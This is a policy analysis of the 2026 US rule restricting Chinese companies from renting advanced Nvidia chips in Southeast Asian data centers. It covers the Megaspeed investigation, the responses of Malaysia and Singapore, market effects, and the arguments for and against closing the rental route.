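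Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025. Police and customs officers suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations when buying servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said the authorities had released Alice Huang because they had no basis for further prosecution. The investigation of Megaspeed continues.

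Two press reports suggest where Nvidia chips linked to Megaspeed or its founder, Huang, may have gone. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, according to Tan in The Business Times. That would be offshore computing rather than smuggling. On 28 November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. Chips in Shanghai are much stronger evidence that someone violated export rules, but Huang's link to the site does not prove that Megaspeed supplied them.

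On 23 November (the 24th in Asia), BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Anyone sending them an item covered by US export rules now needs a license, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, which is not a finding that diversion took place. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

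Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it takes US export rules extremely seriously. One of the other listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, and that it will use every legal avenue to defend itself.

### Malaysia tells operators to comply

The Megaspeed case quickly changed how Malaysian ministers talked about chips. On 10 November the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had received neither credible evidence nor a formal request from abroad. Two days later he said "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate the company if it bought GPUs for its own use in data centers. On 13 November his ministry, MITI, denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any chips had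 left the country. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026).

Two days after BIS released its rule on remote access, Johari said that Malaysian data centers should comply with it. He promised to ask Washington how the licensing would work and to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved projects. He also said that Malaysia had still received no evidence that data center tenants had re-exported chips illegally.

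After the Entity List announcement, MITI had the Malaysian Investment Development Authority advise operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. This advice is broader than the US listing, which restricts the supply of US-controlled items and does not by itself prohibit renting out floor space. MITI disputed BIS's listing of PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. The company is Indonesian and, according to MITI, neither runs a data center in Malaysia nor rents space in one.

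Malaysia's policy has changed more in practice than in principle since 2025. In June 2025, MITI was already advising companies to follow foreign export controls that applied to them. The government is now passing on US requirements to every project and naming companies that operators should turn away. Neither step amounts to a Malaysian ban on Chinese tenants.

The government is also considering a law to monitor data centers. Under Johari's proposal, companies planning to build one would disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they are bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). That would make missing chips easier to spot. But to detect large rentals to Chinese companies, Malaysia would also need to know who the tenants are and how much computing power each uses.

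### Singapore enforces its own law

Singapore's government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies to take them into account. It acts when a company breaks Singaporean law, for example by lying to a supplier about who will use its servers. Prosecutors can therefore pursue smugglers, because smuggling usually involves false paperwork, but they have little legal basis for acting against a company that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer.

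Wong said on 24 November that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls, and that his government was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) gives no details of the mechanism, but it could build on the joint inspection of Megaspeed in 2025.

Cooperation between Singapore and the United States has been uneven. Singapore asked the United States for information about the Megaspeed case, but Wong said "not all of it was forthcoming". Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said the American server maker Supermicro had also given investigators very little help. Teo discussed the case with senior officials in Washington on 12 and 13 November. After BIS released its rule, she said Singapore was asking US officials how the rule would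 work and how legitimate businesses could keep their access to chips, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

### Indonesia and Thailand

Indonesia and Thailand have been much less vocal, and neither government appears to have set out a detailed public position on Chinese tenants in its data centers. Like Malaysia and Singapore, they now need US licenses for new chips, and each has a Megaspeed company on the Entity List.

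Indonesia's Indosat rents computing to the Shanghai start-up INF Tech at a scale far above the new US threshold. Unless the rental qualifies for an exemption, Indosat must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 to keep that customer. So far the decision rests with BIS and Indosat, not the Indonesian government. Thailand has no publicly reported Chinese rental of comparable size.

### Early effects on financing and construction

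Investors began to pull back before BIS released its rule. The Megaspeed scandal broke over the weekend of 7 and 8 November, and Washington was expected to tighten its controls. By 13 November the market value of YTL Power, which owns YTL's data center business, had fallen by an eighth, or RM5.5 billion. Unnamed bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months.

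Shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November as Malaysian markets reacted to the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The fall reflects investors' fears and does not show that any projects were canceled.

Samuel Tan, who runs Olive Tree Property Consultants, gave Mustaffa a more moderate account of the market in Johor: "Capital has not fled the market, but has become more selective." He expected developers to struggle for funding if they relied mainly on Chinese tenants or could not show how they would meet the US requirements.

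An unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data center project gave the most pessimistic estimate, saying that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But he also said that operators had signed for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, reserving half of the capacity for Chinese clients and accepting that they might pay a penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. Malaysia's 117 projects have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, roughly 17 times Teoh's figure for the country's current capacity.

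Investment approvals may also have already been slowing. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data center investment in the first half of 2026, which leaves only about RM28 billion for the third quarter if the official totals use the same definition. A few large projects can swing a quarterly figure, so this is not firm evidence of a downturn, but it does mean that a weak fourth quarter would not be entirely due to the rule.

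The effects will differ greatly between operators. Those that mainly serve social media and e-commerce companies are less exposed, because much of that work does not need advanced AI chips and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems from its limits on Chinese tenants. An operator without Chinese customers avoids those limits but still needs a US license for new chips, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. American cloud companies with few Chinese customers are therefore best placed. A Malaysian operator that bought its chips for a single Chinese AI developer could lose its main tenant and struggle to buy chips for a replacement.

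## Would closing the route do more good than harm?

Closing the route would probably slow Chinese AI developers, judging by how they reacted when Washington moved to close it in November 2026. The harm to the United States is less clear. It could lose some insight into Chinese AI and would no longer be able to threaten closure, which it might need to do later. China could also retaliate by restricting the US supply of rare earths. Whether the good outweighs the harm depends largely on how soon Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's.

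### Does it make sense to ban sales but allow rentals?

US officials mainly argue that if a Chinese company may not buy a chip because of what it could do with it, the company should not be able to rent the chip for the same purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its rule treats remote access more like physical shipments, which are already controlled. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls, according to Carnegie's Tan.

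Consistency alone is a weak argument for closing the route. Washington could be just as consistent by selling China the chips, and it has considered applications to export the H200 since January. Renting chips also differs from owning them, though the difference matters little for training.

The practical version of the argument is stronger because rentals undo much of what the sales ban achieves. Based on King's lower limit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that rentals could increase China's computing power by at least 60% in 2026.

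### How much do Chinese developers need rented chips?

The case for closing the route also assumes that computing power is one of the main limits on Chinese developers, and their recent behavior supports this. On 12 November, four days before BIS released its rule, The Business Times (2026) reported in *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington could act. A major cloud provider had discussed the idea internally, some companies had contacted data center operators, and smaller laboratories were considering it. These were only inquiries, but companies with a good domestic alternative would have had little reason to hurry.

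The effects reported after the rule are stronger evidence. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China."

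This evidence calls for some caution because Moonshot was making a forecast, and a company running late may welcome an outside cause to blame. Z.AI's delay emerged within two weeks of the rule taking effect, although operators with existing Chinese tenants have until 17 February to get a license. Perhaps operators withdrew early or Z.AI lost capacity it had planned to add. Still, Chinese developers have no obvious interest in persuading Washington that its controls work.

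The gap between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of the effect of offshore training, because it also depends on how fast the American laboratories move, on each side's researchers and methods, on how much Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, and on the chips they own or smuggle. If the route were closed and the gap widened next year, the American laboratories might have sped up. Chinese developers might also find better methods and keep the gap unchanged, yet still be worse off than they would have been with rented chips. A small gap today could mean either that rentals have helped a great deal or that chips matter less than American officials think.

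### Can a data center tell civilian from military work?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the main security argument about the original chip controls of 2022. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, CSIS concluded that US controls cannot effectively target the military alone, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the armed forces access to the best commercial AI.

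A data center operator would struggle to make the distinction. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical means. Even an operator that looked would often see only a language model in training, and the same model could later summarize customer complaints or intelligence reports.

Renting has also given blacklisted companies access to restricted chips. The speech recognition company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 but could rent it through third parties, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. Neither example proves military use, but both show that rentals were not limited to ordinary businesses.

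The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, prefers narrower controls. Its *AI Export Controls*, written about an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill, recommends focusing on specific dangers, such as autonomous drones and targeting systems, or blocking access to the underlying models. Controls on specific uses are hard to apply to training, which happens before anyone has chosen a use.

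But one of the think tank's own examples weakens the military argument for closing the route. Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army built an intelligence tool from Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. Closing the route could delay the Chinese military's access to the best models, but it could still adapt capable published models instead of training its own.

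### Leverage and visibility

Rented chips remain outside China, where Washington can press the operator to cut off the tenant. Tan sees this as a reason to wait. The United States could save the cutoff until Chinese AI became more threatening, but could use it only once. Acting early would sacrifice that leverage for a small immediate gain and give Beijing another reason to build up its own chip industry.

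Supporters of controls think closing the route would increase US leverage. The Trump administration has already suspended some export controls partly in exchange for continued access to Chinese rare earths. If Chinese companies cannot rent the best chips, permission to buy slightly weaker ones becomes more valuable. Waiting also has a drawback, since a cutoff would stop the next training run but could not take back the models Chinese companies had already trained.

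The claim that Washington can act only once seems too strong. BIS decides on licenses case by case, so it can approve some rentals and reject others as relations change. But it cannot undo the warning to Chinese companies, which now know they could lose access and will plan for that even if BIS approves their data center providers' applications.

Allowing rentals might also help American intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which could reveal what Chinese developers are building. Outsiders cannot judge how valuable this is, but the law gives Washington a much clearer route to Oracle's records than to those of Indosat in Indonesia or Datasection in Japan. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries for this reason. The intelligence argument therefore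 supports rentals from American cloud companies more strongly than rentals from Malaysian ones.

### Nvidia and the cloud companies

According to Tan, Nvidia contends that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. The argument has some merit, since developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. But Nvidia also has a commercial interest in broad access, because it gets paid whether a Malaysian operator uses its chips for a local bank or for ByteDance.

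Nvidia declined to comment on Reuters' December report about its Chinese customers.

The sums at stake are large. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over US$4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, one source told Reuters, and Alibaba's planned overseas spending was larger. Tencent's reported contract in Japan costs only about $400 million a year, so either Tencent also planned to buy many chips or it rents far more than journalists have found.

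Nvidia would lose less if other customers wanted the same chips. BIS seems to have thought in January that production capacity was scarce. One condition for exporting the H200, published in the Federal Register, is that making chips for China must not use factory capacity needed for American customers.

A policy that protects Nvidia's sales may hurt American AI developers. Supporters of controls argue that Chinese competitors could use rented American chips to match US models sooner, perhaps at lower cost, and win customers around the world.

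Cloud companies also have interests on both sides. Industry groups have resisted the Remote Access Security Act, which they see as a sweeping new power over an international service, according to Tan. But the November rule gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. Companies headquartered in the United States need no country license to bring chips into Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand, where the largest of them are investing more than $21 billion. If Oracle lost some of its work for ByteDance, it could win customers from Malaysian operators that are waiting for chips.

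### Will Chinese companies switch to Chinese chips?

Opponents warn that restrictions will push Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers, and some spending has begun to shift. Tencent is considering shifting up to half its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals, two sources told Reuters. Some of that could go to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, though Huawei will probably remain its largest domestic supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips and will keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

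Moving a budget does not replace the lost computing power. The sources said Chinese chip production cannot keep up with demand. They also expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Tencent's overall spending to fall next year. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company could lower its long-term data center target of 20 gigawatts. Other factors may have contributed to these cuts, but if Chinese chips were a ready substitute, the companies could have kept their plans and changed suppliers.

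The November rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to switch to domestic chips, because it also restricts Chinese chip designers' use of foreign factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally steered them toward processes that are more than a decade old. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding output. The rule therefore probably reduces the total computing power available to Chinese developers for the next year or two. Later, the money that would have gone to Nvidia could pay for better Chinese chips, though analysts told Reuters there was no assurance that these would catch up.

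Part of this shift would have happened anyway. Beijing requires Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips and is reportedly considering its own restrictions on imports, according to Tan. It also reacted coolly to the offer of H200s. Renting abroad offered companies a way around this push for self-sufficiency, which Washington did not create. A company that had to put Huawei chips in its Chinese data centers could still train its best models on Nvidia chips in Johor.

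Data centers in Southeast Asia might also turn to Chinese chips if American ones came with too many obligations. This is unlikely soon, because Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export, but the risk could grow if supply improves. Southeast Asia's market for rented data center space is forecast to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Chinese tenants cannot escape the rule by moving from an American cloud company to a Malaysian one, because the same limits apply to any operator using the restricted chips.

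### Beijing's case

Two Chinese ministries condemned the rule on 17 November, the day after BIS released it. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and disrupted global supply chains. The Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun called such practices "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

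Beijing's objection to policing business in other countries has some merit, although its defense of normal trade is awkward given its own pressure on companies to avoid foreign chips. A Malaysian operator that rents servers to a Shanghai company breaks no Malaysian law. The best American reply is that nobody has to buy US-controlled chips and the United States can attach conditions to their supply. That argument is stronger for future shipments than for chips operators have already bought lawfully.

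The objection is stronger because BIS did not ask affected companies for comments first, and other parts of the US government wrote the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying.

Retaliation could do the most harm. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China responded with broad restrictions on rare earth exports, though Tan notes that US tariffs were also a cause. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. China controls 93% of the world's magnet production, on which the American defense industry depends. Both ministries threatened to respond to the November rule, but neither said how.

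### Can data centers check every customer?

Any restriction on Chinese tenants requires operators to find out who their tenants are. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Scott Wise (2026) advises companies to expect more thorough customer verification and documentation of individual transactions. BIS can't do much of this work itself. According to Tan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that checking hardware exports alone strains BIS's resources.

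A determined tenant can hide by using an anonymous shell company, disguising its location with a virtual private network, or dividing its work among several data centers. The company that flew hard drives to Malaysia had already set up a local entity with Malaysian directors.

Large training runs are easier to police than ordinary cloud accounts. Few customers want thousands of advanced chips for months, and an operator with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars at stake can afford to investigate the buyer. A tenant can split its contracts, but a very large training run still needs its chips to work closely together. Checks will probably miss some smaller or well-disguised tenants but catch most rentals as large as Tencent's.

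The American Action Forum warned that universities might need licenses to let foreign students use chips and cloud services. That concern applies more to broad legislation than to the November rule, which covers large amounts of computing power for companies headquartered in certain countries.

### Middle positions

Some proposals would restrict only the riskiest rentals. Tan suggests strict identity checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audits of any tenant whose use exceeds a set amount. BIS would then review licenses only for clusters large enough to train a leading model. The January rule on the H200 already takes a similar approach inside China by requiring the buyer to screen its remote users.

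It is hard to decide where to set the limit. A threshold based on Tan's view of what it takes to train a leading model would exempt INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia, which may be large enough to train one of the better recent Chinese models. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP covers that cluster, but it also covers companies that only want to serve a popular chatbot. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold as a key issue for industry to raise in comments on the rule.

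Washington could instead let Chinese companies run finished models abroad and restrict only large training runs. This would preserve some revenue for operators and Nvidia while targeting the activity that BIS says it wants to prevent. Operators could often tell the difference without reading customers' data, because training typically keeps many chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, whereas demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls. But the two are getting harder to distinguish, because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and training on the results, and much of that work looks like running a finished model. A customer could also use a model abroad to generate training data and send it to China.

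The same problem affects how Congress defines a cloud service. The Senate's Remote Access Security Act covers renting machines, but IAPS points out that a customer could also train a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines. It recommends covering these platforms too, but being careful with ordinary software, because a law that covered all online software could also let BIS control foreigners' access to American AI models.
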